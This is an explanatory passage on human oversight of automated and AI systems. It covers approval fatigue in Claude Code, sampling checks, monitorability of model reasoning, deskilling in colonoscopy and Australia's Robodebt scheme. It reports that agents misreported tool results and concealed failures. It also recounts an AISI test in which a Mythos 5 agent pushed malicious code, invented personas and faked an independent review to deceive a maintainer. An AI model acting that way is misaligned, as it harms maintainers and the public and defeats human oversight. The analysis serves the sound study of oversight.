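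Outsiders cannot check whether the first condition holds. Senator Ed Markey asked seven companies, including Waymo, Tesla and Zoox, how often their remote staff intervene, and none disclosed it, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). Without the intervention rate, nobody outside a company can tell whether a ratio of 43 reflects very capable cars or very thin staffing. The companies also decide for themselves how much network delay between car and helper is safe. Markey's office argues that remote assistance needs far stricter safeguards when nobody is behind the wheel than when the car has a human backup. This seems right, since the remote helper is then the only person who can act.

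### Managing a crowd of agents

Office workers who use several AI agents face the same limit. In *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) studied staff at Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. By August 2026, agents were working six hours in interactive sessions for every hour employees worked. Wilmers and colleagues conclude that human attention now limits how much the agents produce.

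*Anthropic and the changing nature of work* (Hochstein, 2026) cites estimates of how long employees would need to read everything their agents write in a week. At 250 words a minute, it would take marketing and communications staff 12 hours, legal and policy staff 26, finance staff 43, and engineers and researchers 424. The last figure exceeds the 168 hours in a week, and Anthropic would need more than ten people reading full time for each engineer or researcher.

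The estimate of 424 hours is too high because much of an agent's output is intermediate work that nobody has to see, but it is also too low because finding the mistake in a program takes much longer than reading it. Even without the intermediate work, the total would be far more than a working week.

*An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that agents spent 80% of the elapsed time in Claude sessions waiting for a person's input. Some of that waiting is unrelated to supervision, because people go to lunch and to meetings, but it still creates a strong incentive to remove human checks. Doubling the agent's speed would shorten such a session by only 10%, while eliminating the waiting would shorten it by 80%. Hochstein points out that the study never discusses whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. If it doesn't, a careful check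 is worth leaving an agent idle.

Quiroz-Gutierrez writes that the share of employees' interactive sessions spent managing agents, rather than on the task itself, rose from 10% to 22%. Supervision is harder because agents don't rank their requests well. An engineer quoted by Hochstein compared them to children who ask for help opening a juice box as urgently as they would for a bleeding finger. If every request looks equally serious, a supervisor has to open each one to find the cases that need her attention.

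Anthropic is an unusual workplace because its staff believe in the product and feel pressure to use it. A benefits office would probably adopt agents more slowly and have duties to claimants that a software company doesn't, but its clerks would read at about the same speed.

### Approval fatigue

The obvious way to supervise an agent is to make it ask permission before each action. Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, originally did this by default, and its users approved 97% of the requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

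Such a high rate doesn't prove that people were careless, since most of the commands were probably safe. To find out whether users were reading the requests, somebody had to include one they should refuse.

In an Anthropic study, 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks in an environment built for the study. They knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests.

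Approval fatigue occurs when someone who has to approve a long run of requests, nearly all of them harmless, gradually stops reading them. It differs from automation bias because a tired approver never reaches the information that might contradict the system. Her behaviour is also fairly reasonable from her point of view. If one command in a thousand is dangerous and each takes ten seconds to read, she has to read for nearly three hours to find one, and interrupt her main work a thousand times to do it.

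Fatigue explains less of the result than it might seem to, however, because the testers missed about 83% of the dangerous commands even early in a session, before they had much chance to tire. Perhaps some couldn't recognise a dangerous command, and others didn't much care what happened to a project that wasn't theirs. Programmers protecting their own work might do better. The testers who got through 50 requests may also have been the ones who clicked fastest, in which case the comparison between early and late requests would partly reflect differences between testers. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the outcome, because it published the study to justify replacing human approval with an automatic reviewer. Still, human approval would look weak even if the true catch rate were three times the reported 13.6%.

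By June 2026, almost half of those who ran Claude Code from the command line had written a rule that let some commands run without their approval, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off. A policy that requires constant approval can therefore leave an organisation with less oversight than a less strict policy would, if staff respond by turning the requests off.

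Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code showed them before starting work, compared with 3% of individual requests. A plan gives the user something she has an opinion about, when she is already thinking about the task. Some of those rejections surely reflect taste, or second thoughts about what she wanted, so 39% isn't the rate at which users caught errors. But the difference suggests that people give more thought to a few large questions than to hundreds of small ones. The benefits office could apply this by asking a clerk to approve a proposed change to how the system treats late forms, instead of each late form.

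### From approving to interrupting

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that experienced users of Claude Code let it run without approval more often than beginners did, but also interrupted it more often. The paper draws on millions of interactions, from a period when Claude Code still asked for approval of each action by default. People who had used it fewer than 50 times let it run without any approval in about 20% of sessions. By their 750th session, users did so in over 40%. Beginners interrupted it in 5% of turns (stretches of work between the user's messages), and experienced users in around 9%.

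In the terms used earlier, these users moved from in the loop to on the loop. Anthropic takes the rise in interruptions as a sign that they were still actively monitoring the agent, and argues that good oversight means being able to intervene when it matters rather than approving everything. The Decoder, a technology news site, was less impressed and wrote of the same figures that experienced users "don't intervene much more often".

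Anthropic used Claude to classify the reasons for 500,000 interruptions. In 32% of cases, users were supplying missing technical context or correcting the agent, which is oversight in the full sense. In 17% they stopped it because it was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% they already had what they needed. The rise in the interruption rate from 5% to 9% therefore doesn't show that experienced users catch more errors. Users who approve each step can also reject one without interrupting the agent, so those who let it run freely have more occasions to interrupt.

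Among the actions of agents that other companies had built on Claude, 87% of those in the simplest tasks had some human involvement, compared with 67% of those in the most complex. Anthropic suggests two possible reasons: approving every step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows, and experienced users may bring more of the complex tasks. Both are plausible, but neither is very reassuring, because a complex task gives an agent more ways to go wrong.

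Claude Code made up for some of this by stopping to ask questions, which it did more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. These questions help when the agent is unsure, but not when it is confident and wrong. They also use up attention, as shown by Anthropic's own staff, who leave their agents waiting for 80% of session time.

### Checks before an action nobody can undo

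An overseer who interrupts a system or reviews its actions afterwards relies on being able to undo its mistakes. If an agent changes a file, someone can restore it a week later as long as the office kept the old version, but no one can undo the disclosure if the agent emails a claimant's medical history to the wrong person. A check on an irreversible action therefore has to come before the action, however much delay that causes.

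Irreversible actions seem to be rare. When Anthropic had Claude classify nearly a million actions by agents, only 0.8% appeared irreversible. At that rate, an agent that takes 1,000 actions a day and asks for approval only before irreversible ones would ask eight times. A reviewer can read eight requests properly and is much less likely to develop approval fatigue. This is the best argument for the checkpoints that IMDA recommends, because they protect the overseer's attention as well as the claimant. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, despite its figures on how badly people review commands.

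Someone has to decide which actions count as irreversible, which is difficult. Claude classified each action separately here, but several actions that could be undone individually may be irreversible in combination. An agent might copy a database, change where the backups go and then delete the original, and only the last step would look alarming.

Time also turns reversible decisions into irreversible ones. The benefits office can formally reverse any refusal by paying the money later, but if the claimant loses her home after perhaps three weeks, the back payment doesn't return it. An office that relies on reviewing decisions afterward should therefore check them beforehand whenever finding an error would take longer than the claimant can wait.

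### Checking a sample

For everything else, the office can check a random sample. If a share p of all decisions is wrong, the chance that n randomly chosen decisions are all right is (1−p)ⁿ. This chance is 5% when p is approximately 3/n. So if a reviewer checks n random cases and finds no errors, she can say with 95% confidence that the true error rate is below 3/n. Here, 95% confidence means that if the rate were 3/n or higher, a sample would contain no errors at most one time in twenty.

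A sample of 300 claims with no errors thus puts the error rate below 1%. Checking the sample takes one clerk 30 hours at six minutes per claim, compared with 1,000 hours for checking every claim. The time needed barely depends on volume. A sample of 300 would support the same conclusion if the office decided a million claims a week, whereas any form of case-by-case review takes longer as the number of claims grows.

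The benefits system gets 2% of claims wrong, so a sample of 300 would contain about six errors. The office could infer from six errors only that the true rate is between roughly 0.7% and 4.3%, so it would notice a disaster but not a slow deterioration. If the clerk checked only 50 claims a week, she would find no errors in about 36% of weeks, even though 200 claimants received a wrong decision in each of those weeks.

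Sampling does little for those claimants. Reviewers who check a sample of 300 decisions find six of the 200 wrong ones. The office learns how good its system is, but it then has to act on this by fixing a rule, taking a type of claim away from the system or reopening old cases. The other 194 wrong decisions still need another remedy, such as an appeal.

A random sample can also miss a small group entirely. Suppose 1% of claimants are seasonal workers with irregular pay. A sample of 300 will include about three of them, and even if all three decisions are correct, the error rate for that group could still be over 60%. The office should therefore draw extra cases from refusals and from groups where it has reason to expect problems, and weight the results when it calculates an overall rate.

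The rule of 3/n also assumes that the reviewer recognises every error she sees. If she notices only 60% of them, a sample with no detected errors puts the true error rate below 5/n rather than 3/n. The time that sampling saves is best spent checking each sampled case more carefully. A clerk with 300 claims to check has time to phone an employer or ask a colleague for a second opinion.

### Utah's staged pilot

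A regulator could combine prior approval, later review and sampling. Suppose a state lets a company's AI system issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. The system can choose only from a short list of topical treatments. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. From then until the 500th patient, a physician reviews the system's decisions after it makes them. After that, a physician checks a weekly sample.

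If the physicians find no errors among the first 100 patients, the 3/n rule puts the system's error rate below 3%. Finding none among the first 500 would put it below 0.6%, or below 1% if the physicians notice only 60% of errors. That is a sensible amount of evidence to require before relaxing the checks on a cream that a patient can stop using. The order of the stages also makes sense, because physicians can stop a bad prescription from reaching the patient at the start, when they know least about the system.

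Five hundred patients are too few to reveal rare problems. If the system mishandles one patient in 1,000, perhaps someone with an unusual allergy, there is a 61% chance that no such patient appears among the first 500 and the physicians move on to weekly sampling without having seen the fault. The first 500 are also not a random sample. People who sign up early for an AI prescription may be younger or healthier than those who follow.

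The size of the weekly sample limits what it can show. At 30 prescriptions a week, a week without errors lets the physicians conclude only that the error rate is below 10%, and they would need about 17 weeks to see another 500. They can combine those weeks only if the system and its patients stay the same throughout. If the company updates the model in week nine, the physicians should restart the count.

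Much of the scheme's safety comes from its short list of creams, which keeps the worst possible mistake fairly mild. A state that copied the numbers 100 and 500 for a drug that can cause permanent harm would not have that protection.

### Approval at set events

Many public agencies are not organised to collect evidence week after week. Schmitz, Rystrøm and Batzner (2025), in *Oversight Structures for Agentic AI in Public-Sector Organizations*, interviewed six officials at six German agencies, three of them federal, two state and one municipal. In these agencies, separate units for data protection, cybersecurity and accessibility examine digital projects and can veto them. Project teams consult these units when they start a project, process a new kind of data, move from a trial to wider use, or add a feature. The agencies generally don't treat oversight as continuing after a unit has given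 its approval.

Reviewing a system's first decisions and then stopping is a reasonable way to oversee ordinary software. A program that applies fixed rules behaves the same way until somebody changes it, and it can be checked again then. The method works poorly for a system whose performance can change without any decision by the agency, because its supplier has updated the model or because different people have started to apply. In the prescribing example, it would mean reviewing only the first 100 patients.

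Schmitz and colleagues argue that AI agents will make the problem worse. If every notable action an agent took counted as an event, the specialist units would receive more requests than they could handle, and communication between them and the project teams is already slow. Several officials described the relationship as adversarial, and some said they cut back a project before showing it to the compliance staff. Schmitz and colleagues therefore want much of the oversight to move to the departments that use the agents, with some central control remaining.

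That assigns supervision to the people who have the relevant knowledge but the least time. The same officials said that their colleagues outside the digital units had heavy workloads and few digital skills, and saw overseeing imperfect tools as one more burden. A department given this duty without extra staff would face the same problem as the five reviewers who had 54 seconds a claim.

Six interviews cannot show how common any of this is. The first author recruited all six officials through a course on AI in the public sector that he coordinated, so they are probably more interested in the subject than most of their colleagues. Schmitz and colleagues caution against applying the results directly to other countries. The interviews also mostly concern how agencies handle existing digital projects, so the conclusions about agents are a forecast. The interviews do establish that approval at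 set events is normal practice in at least a few agencies, at different levels of government, where one might have expected staff to be ahead of those in other agencies.

Public-administration research has hardly studied AI agents. Rystrøm and colleagues examined 91 of the most-cited papers on AI in government from 2019 to 2025, but agents began to emerge only in 2023, so these papers had little chance to cover them. In 41% of the papers, the conclusions were more general than the system under study could support. A finding about a risk score that an official reads once a day may apply poorly to an agent that acts all day. Rystrøm and colleagues also know of no test that accurately measures how well agents perform administrative tasks.

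They nevertheless conclude that agents need oversight while they run, because checking the results afterwards comes too late to stop a harmful series of actions. An agency can afford to have a person oversee the few actions that can't be undone, but it would need the 33 clerks, or more, to oversee all the others.

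## What overseers can see, and how they lose the skill to judge

An overseer who has plenty of time for the few decisions that matter most can still oversee them poorly. She may approve a wrong refusal because she cannot see what went wrong, or because she no longer knows what a right answer looks like.

### What she has to know

In the benefits office, Sterz and colleagues' condition of epistemic access requires the overseer to know the facts of the case, the system's grounds for its decision, and how the system usually fails. Suppose the system refuses a claim because it has counted a one-off insurance payment as monthly income. The overseer can see from the bank statements that the refusal is wrong. If she knows the system's grounds, she can go straight to the income figure. And if she knows that the system often misreads irregular payments, she can pick out this claim before opening the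 file.

Knowing where a system is weak saves overseers the most work. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) describes a study in which experts in psychology and computer science oversaw an AI system that marked student tests. They had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or less than 15 seconds each. Many checked every answer anyway, and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to work out where the AI was weak and look there for points it should not have given. They also wanted more insight into what the AI could do and how it reached its marks. These findings describe how the experts experienced the work and do not measure how many errors they caught.

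As a system grows more autonomous, its overseers have less of each kind of knowledge. A clerk who interviews a claimant learns things that aren't on any form, but when the system collects the documents itself, she sees only what it collected. As the system takes more steps, its grounds for a decision get longer and harder to follow. An office learns about the system's usual failures mainly by comparing its decisions with those of people doing the same work. Once nobody does that work, the office can no longer make the comparison, and what it learned earlier may not hold after the next update to the model.

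### From a score to an agent's own account

Software that follows fixed rules is the easiest to inspect, because a clerk can trace a refusal to the rule that produced it. A model trained on past cases may give her only a risk score, which depends on many numerical weights she can't interpret individually. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, point out that the techniques that made predictions more accurate also made them harder to explain. She can still compare a single score with the file. But if the system writes a two-page assessment of the claimant's circumstances, there may be no single correct version to compare it with.

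An AI agent adds a record of what it did. It might request bank statements, email an employer, read the reply, calculate the claimant's income and draft the refusal. Ordinary software logs some of this, such as when the agent sent the email. The agent's model writes the rest, including what the employer supposedly confirmed and why the claim fails. If the employer never replied and the agent wrote "income confirmed", the clerk sees a tidy file containing a false statement. Mitchell and colleagues cite studies in which agents misreported what their tools had returned, or wrote reports that concealed their own failures. To catch this, the clerk has to look for the employer's reply and read it.

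Many models write out their reasoning in ordinary language before they act, which is called a chain of thought. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Bengio, Bloom and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a unique opportunity because overseers can read the text for signs that a model intends to misbehave, though it adds that the method is imperfect and misses some misbehaviour. The text may not match what drove the action, and overseers may not get the original text. The Record reports that Anthropic uses a smaller model to summarise the reasoning of its Mythos 5 model, and that the company's own research has often found such reasoning logs inaccurate. An inaccurate log can still contain useful clues, but it is not a reliable account of why the model acted.

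The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) judged in May 2026 that existing ways of overseeing AI systems largely worked but depended on features of current models that might not last. In December, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported that several of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor were weakening. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reported that some were weakening faster than the institute had anticipated. An office that relies on reading its agent's reasoning should therefore make sure it could still oversee the agent without that reasoning, mostly by keeping the documents the agent used.

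### What explanations do for the reader

Experiments in which systems explain their decisions to overseers, who otherwise can't see the grounds for them, have had disappointing results. Explanations did not change how much the Dutch police officers described earlier trusted their software. Mitchell and colleagues, drawing on a wider body of research, agree with Green that explanations can increase unwarranted trust. They add that people rarely engage with the details and that an explanation may be wrong. People also take shortcuts, such as treating fluent writing or citations as a sign of accuracy. Experienced programmers who oversaw coding agents assumed that an agent would follow its plan, and that code was correct if it passed its automated tests.

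Explanations seem to do better at teaching. Faas and colleagues cite research in which explanations helped users learn, which might make those users better overseers later even if the explanations don't help them catch current errors.

The break-even formula helps to show why explanations so often disappoint. An explanation that merely persuades is most dangerous when the system is often wrong. If explanations make every decision sound more reasonable, the reviewer who overturns 60% of wrong decisions and 2% of right ones might overturn half as many of each. Her ratio would still be 30. With the system that gets 20% of claims wrong, the errors left after her review would rise from 960 to 1,480. With the system that gets 2% wrong, they would fall from 276 to 238, but only because her review had been adding more errors than it removed and she would now intervene less.

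An explanation helps the clerk judge a decision only if it looks different when the system is wrong. "Refused because monthly income is £2,400, from the bank statement of 3 March" gives her something to check, and if the £2,400 was an insurance payment, she will see that within a minute. "Income history contributed 40% to this score" sounds equally plausible whether the decision is right or wrong. So the office should probably ask its supplier for pointers to evidence before it asks for explanations of how the model works. Pointers won't help much when the system has all the facts right but weighs them badly, because the clerk then needs to be able to judge the claim herself.

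### Bainbridge's irony

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that automation tends to take this ability away.

1. Engineers automate the parts of a job that they know how to automate, which are mostly the routine parts.
2. The person who used to do those parts stops practising. Her skill declines, and so does her awareness of what is going on.
3. The system still can't handle everything, so it leaves her the cases that are rare or difficult.
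4. She therefore meets the hardest cases when she is least prepared for them.

The irony is that a better system makes this worse, because it leaves her less to practise on.

Suppose that before the benefits office bought its software, 33 clerks each decided about 300 claims a week. The system now decides 9,500 of the 10,000 weekly claims and passes the 500 hardest to five clerks, who get 100 each. These clerks no longer see the ordinary claims against which an odd one would stand out, though for some skills 100 hard claims must be better training than 300 easy ones. The arrangement may look fine for years because the five clerks learned the job before the software arrived, but their replacements will not have that experience.

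Losing a skill does harm only if somebody still needs it. An accountant who has forgotten long division can read a balance sheet as well as before. Bainbridge's argument matters for overseers because they must still take over from the system or judge its output. Researchers have to measure how much skill people lose and how quickly.

### Endoscopists with and without AI

The most discussed measurement comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen as the doctor works. The usual measure of quality is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

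*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the centres introduced the software and in the three months after. The doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) before and 145 of 648 (22.4%) after, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The decline remained after adjustment for other factors.

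If the software caused it, experienced doctors lost a lot of skill in a very short time. But the study didn't randomly assign doctors or patients, and it compared two short periods in one country. The season or an existing trend may have affected the result. The patients may also have differed. If doctors tended to use the AI for patients who seemed more likely to have adenomas, the patients they examined without it would have had fewer. *Augmentation or erosion?* treats the result as an early signal, and its search found no other direct evidence of deskilling.

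A Norwegian trial found no such decline. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 examinations before they had the AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The team counted examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least five millimetres.

| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
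|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The inexperienced doctors found more polyps while they had the AI. Their detection rate afterwards was also higher than at the start, but the difference almost disappeared once Pedersen and colleagues adjusted for which doctor did each examination. The three doctors who had found polyps least often at the start each did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase, which raised the group's average. The experienced doctors' detection rate hardly changed.

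The two results conflict less than they seem to. For the experienced doctors, the Norwegian trial's confidence interval includes a fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one. The trial's measure also leaves out the smallest polyps, which are presumably the easiest to miss. In the third phase, doctors worked without AI for dozens or hundreds of examinations in a row, so a brief dip followed by recovery would barely show in the average. The Polish doctors, by contrast, worked without AI while their centres were using it routinely. Finally, the software gave the experienced Norwegian doctors no measurable benefit even while it was running, which suggests they may not have relied on it enough to lose any skill.

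The Norwegian trial has weaknesses similar to the Polish study's, since every doctor went through the phases in the same order and there was no comparison group. It also had very little data on three of the inexperienced doctors after the AI was removed. On present evidence, experienced people may or may not lose detectable skill within months of getting an AI assistant.

Both studies also understate how much skill a benefits clerk could lose. The endoscopists still did colonoscopies by hand, with software pointing things out, but a clerk whose system decides 95% of claims stops doing most of the work. But neither study tested whether the doctors got worse at noticing the software's mistakes, which is the most important skill for an overseer.

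### "Oversight degrades the overseer"

Mitchell and colleagues extend Bainbridge's argument to AI agents, summarizing their case as "oversight degrades the overseer". The person who uses an agent is usually also the one who oversees it, so she has to pursue her own goal while judging whether each step is safe. She must also follow a long plan that the agent carries out faster than she can read. As she does less herself, she understands less of what she is approving, and approval fatigue makes this worse.

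Mitchell and colleagues also describe a feedback loop. Developers often train and evaluate AI systems on whether people approve of the output. A tired overseer approves whatever reads smoothly, so training on her approvals would reward confident summaries that are easy to skim, which would make the next overseer less careful. The mechanism is plausible, and researchers have already found that people prefer models that flatter them. But Mitchell and colleagues present the full loop as a possibility and have no observed case of it.

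Their evidence for lasting damage is mixed in quality. Some of it consists of programmers' complaints that supervising agents is stultifying, which is surely true but doesn't show that those programmers have become worse at it. They also cite an early finding of reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with AI, but nobody knows what that means for catching errors. They consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines, and reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent's user has to authorise actions in a plan that is already running. That difference makes the task harder, but it doesn't show that people can't get better at it. The Norwegian trial, which they do not discuss, is a reason to be more cautious about assuming decline.

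Overseeing causes boredom and fatigue, but overseers lose skill because they have stopped doing the underlying work. A clerk who checks the system in the morning and decides claims herself in the afternoon might stay good at both tasks. The two problems need different remedies, since a break restores attention but does not restore a skill that nobody practises.

Mitchell and colleagues list about two dozen remedies and test none of them. They take most from earlier research and mark a few as their own proposals. The table applies a selection of the remedies to the benefits office.

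| Remedy | What the office would do | Support so far |
|---|---|---|
| Commitment in advance | Have the clerk record her own decision before she sees the system's | Earlier research on AI advice |
| Practice without the system | Have every clerk regularly decide some claims unaided | Earlier research; Mitchell and colleagues report no trial with agents |
| Breaks and rotation | Limit how long anyone reviews, and move people between tasks | Earlier research on fatigue |
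| Planted errors | Slip known mistakes into the queue and count how many she catches | Anthropic's test of permission requests shows that the method can measure vigilance, not that it improves it |
| Tracking requests for evidence | Check whether she asks for more information when more is at stake | New proposal, untested |
| Tracking the agent's style | Check whether its summaries get smoother as she gets tired | New proposal, untested |

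Designs that force people to think before they accept an answer have the most direct support, but Mitchell and colleagues cite early evidence that users may dislike systems that reduce their overreliance on AI. The safer software may therefore do worse in a staff survey. Monitoring the clerk also has drawbacks. It is workplace surveillance, and if the office rewards her for spending longer on difficult claims, she can leave the file open without working on it.

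Practice without the system seems the most promising way to prevent loss of skill, though no trial has shown that it works for people who oversee agents. Each of the five clerks would need only three hours a week to decide 30 claims from scratch. The office could then compare those 150 decisions with the system's and learn how the system fails.

### The student who checked the code

An incident in July 2026 is a rare example of human review working against an agent that was trying to get past it. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 test runs in which agents built on seven different models tried to solve hacking challenges on simulated networks. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks. In ten of the runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Agents built on Mythos 5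 took 17 of them.

In the most serious case, an agent proposed a change containing malicious code to a real open-source program. It then invented several people and used them to press the program's maintainer to approve the change. The maintainer refused.

AISI credits the maintainer with catching the code and separately mentions that a suspicious member of the public had tested it. Reuters (2026) identified that person as Sinan Can Demir, a computer science student in Texas. Demir had been turned down for more than 20 internships and was looking for projects to help with when he came across the proposed change and posted a public warning. The agent denied the accusation and used a second account, which it had also created, to pose as a German engineer who had reviewed the code and found nothing wrong. *Incident Report* (Willison, 2026) reproduces part of the exchange from AISI's technical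 paper, in which the first account thanks the second for "the independent verification".

This nearly worked on Demir, who told Reuters that the replies made him wonder whether he was accusing someone wrongly. He asked Anthropic's chatbot Claude for a second opinion and, according to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026), ran the code himself in an isolated environment. Both confirmed his suspicion. Isolating the code was wise, since the agent briefly gained access to that environment while he was testing.

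Most of the paid testers in Anthropic's study, by contrast, approved a dangerous command that was in plain view. Demir must have had advantages besides expertise, since he was still a student and the testers were doing coding tasks too. He had the code itself, not just the agent's description of it, and could find out what it did without taking anyone's word. He had picked out one proposal and could spend as long on it as he liked, whereas a routine approver has a queue and has just seen fifty harmless requests. He also wasn't waiting for the change, so he lost nothing by rejecting it. The maintainer knew the program, had the power to refuse, and had received a warning from someone outside the conversation the agent was trying to control.

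Much of this was luck. If Demir had looked at a different project that week, the maintainer would have had only the agent's assurances and a fake endorsement to judge by, though the maintainer might have refused anyway. AISI's own staff, who were running the agent, learned what it was doing from a general security alert about unusual data transfers, because they had no dedicated live monitoring of the test. The institute acknowledges that several cases were close calls that depended on human vigilance. It also cautions that these were a few events under unusual conditions, and that it can't be certain when the agent understood that its targets were real.

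The benefits office can reproduce some of what Demir had. It can give the clerk the original documents along with the agent's summary, let her phone the employer, and make sure any second opinion comes from someone whose words the agent can't write. It will be harder to provide an outsider who happens to look. The nearest equivalent is the claimant, who knows the £2,400 was an insurance payment but can point this out only if the refusal letter mentions the figure.

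## Administrators who cannot change a decision

A claimant who spots the £2,400 mistake in her refusal letter may phone the benefits office and reach a clerk who agrees that the decision is wrong. If the clerk has no authority to depart from the system's answer, he or she can't correct it and so lacks what Sterz and colleagues call causal power.

Who is accountable for the refusal then depends on whether the administrator has discretion and whether anyone supervises her, meaning that they check her decisions and can correct them. Each combination of discretion and supervision is prone to a different failure.

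| | Somebody supervises her | Nobody supervises her |
|---|---|---|
| **She has discretion** | Defensive decisions: she avoids departures she would have to justify, even when the facts call for one | Arbitrary decisions: she can favour or punish claimants and never has to explain why |
| **She has no discretion** | Misplaced blame: she answers for outcomes she could not change | No answer at all: a bad rule stays in force because nobody has to notice what it does |

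The oldest of these worries is about officials who have discretion and no supervision. The obvious remedy is to make them apply a rule, which stops a clerk from favouring her friends but leaves the choice of outcome to whoever wrote the rule. Supervising the clerk then does little good, because a check will only confirm that she applied the rule correctly.

### How discretion moved to the programmers

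*Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980), by the political scientist Michael Lipsky, is the classic account of officials with discretion. Teachers, police officers and welfare workers deal with the public face to face. They never have enough time or money to treat every case fully, and their rules leave room for interpretation, so they fall back on routines. Lipsky argued that for the people they deal with, those routines are in effect the policy, even when they differ from the statute.

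*Automated Discretion* (Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens, 2020), which updates a 2002 account by Bovens and Zouridis, describes how computers changed such jobs in the large agencies that decide on benefits, taxes and fines. Until the 1980s, a Dutch caseworker often knew the applicant personally, worked under few detailed rules and rarely answered to anyone outside the office. Female students, for example, got smaller grants because officials assumed that women could sew their own clothes.

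At first, computers only printed the caseworker's decisions neatly. Later the software supplied standard paragraphs of reasons, and then it proposed the decision itself. The caseworker became a "screen-level" bureaucrat, who typed in forms and checked the results. The discretion she had left was in how she read the form, though she could still enter the facts in whatever way produced the answer she wanted. In the 1990s agencies automated the typing too, and citizens began to fill in the forms online. Zouridis and colleagues call the result a system-level bureaucracy. The software makes most decisions, and the people who build and maintain it have the discretion caseworkers used to have, although they never see a case.

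Suppose a benefits office must by law count a claimant's "regular income". A caseworker has to decide whether one insurance payment is regular, but a programmer has to decide this for every kind of payment before seeing any of them, and may not realise that it is a legal question.

By 2014, computers decided 77% of Dutch child benefit applications, and they decide about 90% of the 11 million tax returns that people file each year. The software behind both had grown over decades, and even the agencies' IT experts could not separate the decision rules from the rest of it. Staff had the authority to withdraw a decision, but once the system had recorded it as a code, deleting that code was sometimes technically impossible. In those cases they could only attach a note that the code was wrong, and by then other agencies might have used it in their own decisions.

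Zouridis and colleagues also see gains in the speed and equality of decisions, and they write that the prejudices of individual caseworkers no longer affect who gets public benefits. The claim about prejudice goes too far, since people still handle the cases that the software passes to them, and someone chose the criteria for passing them on. They also cite research by Jorna and Wagenaar, which found that frontline staff had kept some discretion and that the computer system merely hid it. If this is common, some offices that appear to belong in the bottom row of the table actually have officials whose discretion nobody supervises.

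Formally, little has changed, because a minister or senior manager must still approve each new piece of software. The value of this approval depends on whether that person understands what the software will do.

### Robodebt: how averaging made debts

Australia's Robodebt scheme is the best-documented case of what can go wrong. Between 2015 and 2019, the Department of Human Services, which paid benefits, used an automated process to look for people it had overpaid. Catherine Holmes, a former chief justice of Queensland, led the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry. Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints the overview of her findings.

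Australian law bases these benefits on what a person earns each fortnight. The department took the earnings that employers had reported to the tax office, usually as a total for many months or a whole year, and divided them evenly among the fortnights of that period. If the average was higher than the earnings the recipient had reported for a fortnight, the system treated the difference as undeclared income. It then calculated how much less benefit she should have received for that fortnight, and that amount became her debt.

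A hypothetical woman earns A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other half. While on benefits, she truthfully reports that she is earning nothing. Her employer reports A$13,000 for the year, which the system averages to A$500 for each of the 26 fortnights, including the 13 in which she had no pay. If her benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar she earns above A$100 a fortnight, the system calculates that she owes the department A$200 for each fortnight on benefits, or A$2,600 in total, when she actually owes nothing. It may also add a 10% penalty.

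Averaging gives the right answer for someone with steady pay throughout the period, but people on benefits often have irregular work. The department had reason to know that averaging could be wrong. According to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023), an internal analysis in 2014 found that just over 95% of debts calculated by averaging differed from those that staff had worked out by hand. That figure doesn't show how large the differences were, and some may have been trivial, but it was still a strong reason not to bill anyone based on an average.

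### Robodebt: what the department took away from its staff

Before Robodebt, the government already compared tax records with benefit records, and compliance officers reviewed about 20,000 of the most suspicious cases a year. An officer could raise a debt only after reading the file, contacting the recipient and, if that didn't explain the discrepancy, requiring the employer to say what it had paid and when.

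Under Robodebt, the department wrote to people telling them to explain the discrepancy online. If they didn't reply, or couldn't give details that the department accepted, the system averaged their earnings and raised a debt automatically. From September 2016, the department sent 20,000 of these letters a week, equal to the number of cases its officers had previously reviewed in a year.

The savings depended on keeping staff out of the process. Officials deliberately left the compliance team's phone number off the letters and told compliance officers to send people back to the website. Recipients had to find payslips up to five years old, although the department's website had advised them to keep payslips for only six months. In the 2015 pilots, only about 40% of people had made contact. By late January 2017, the department had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76% of those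 who had been through the online process.

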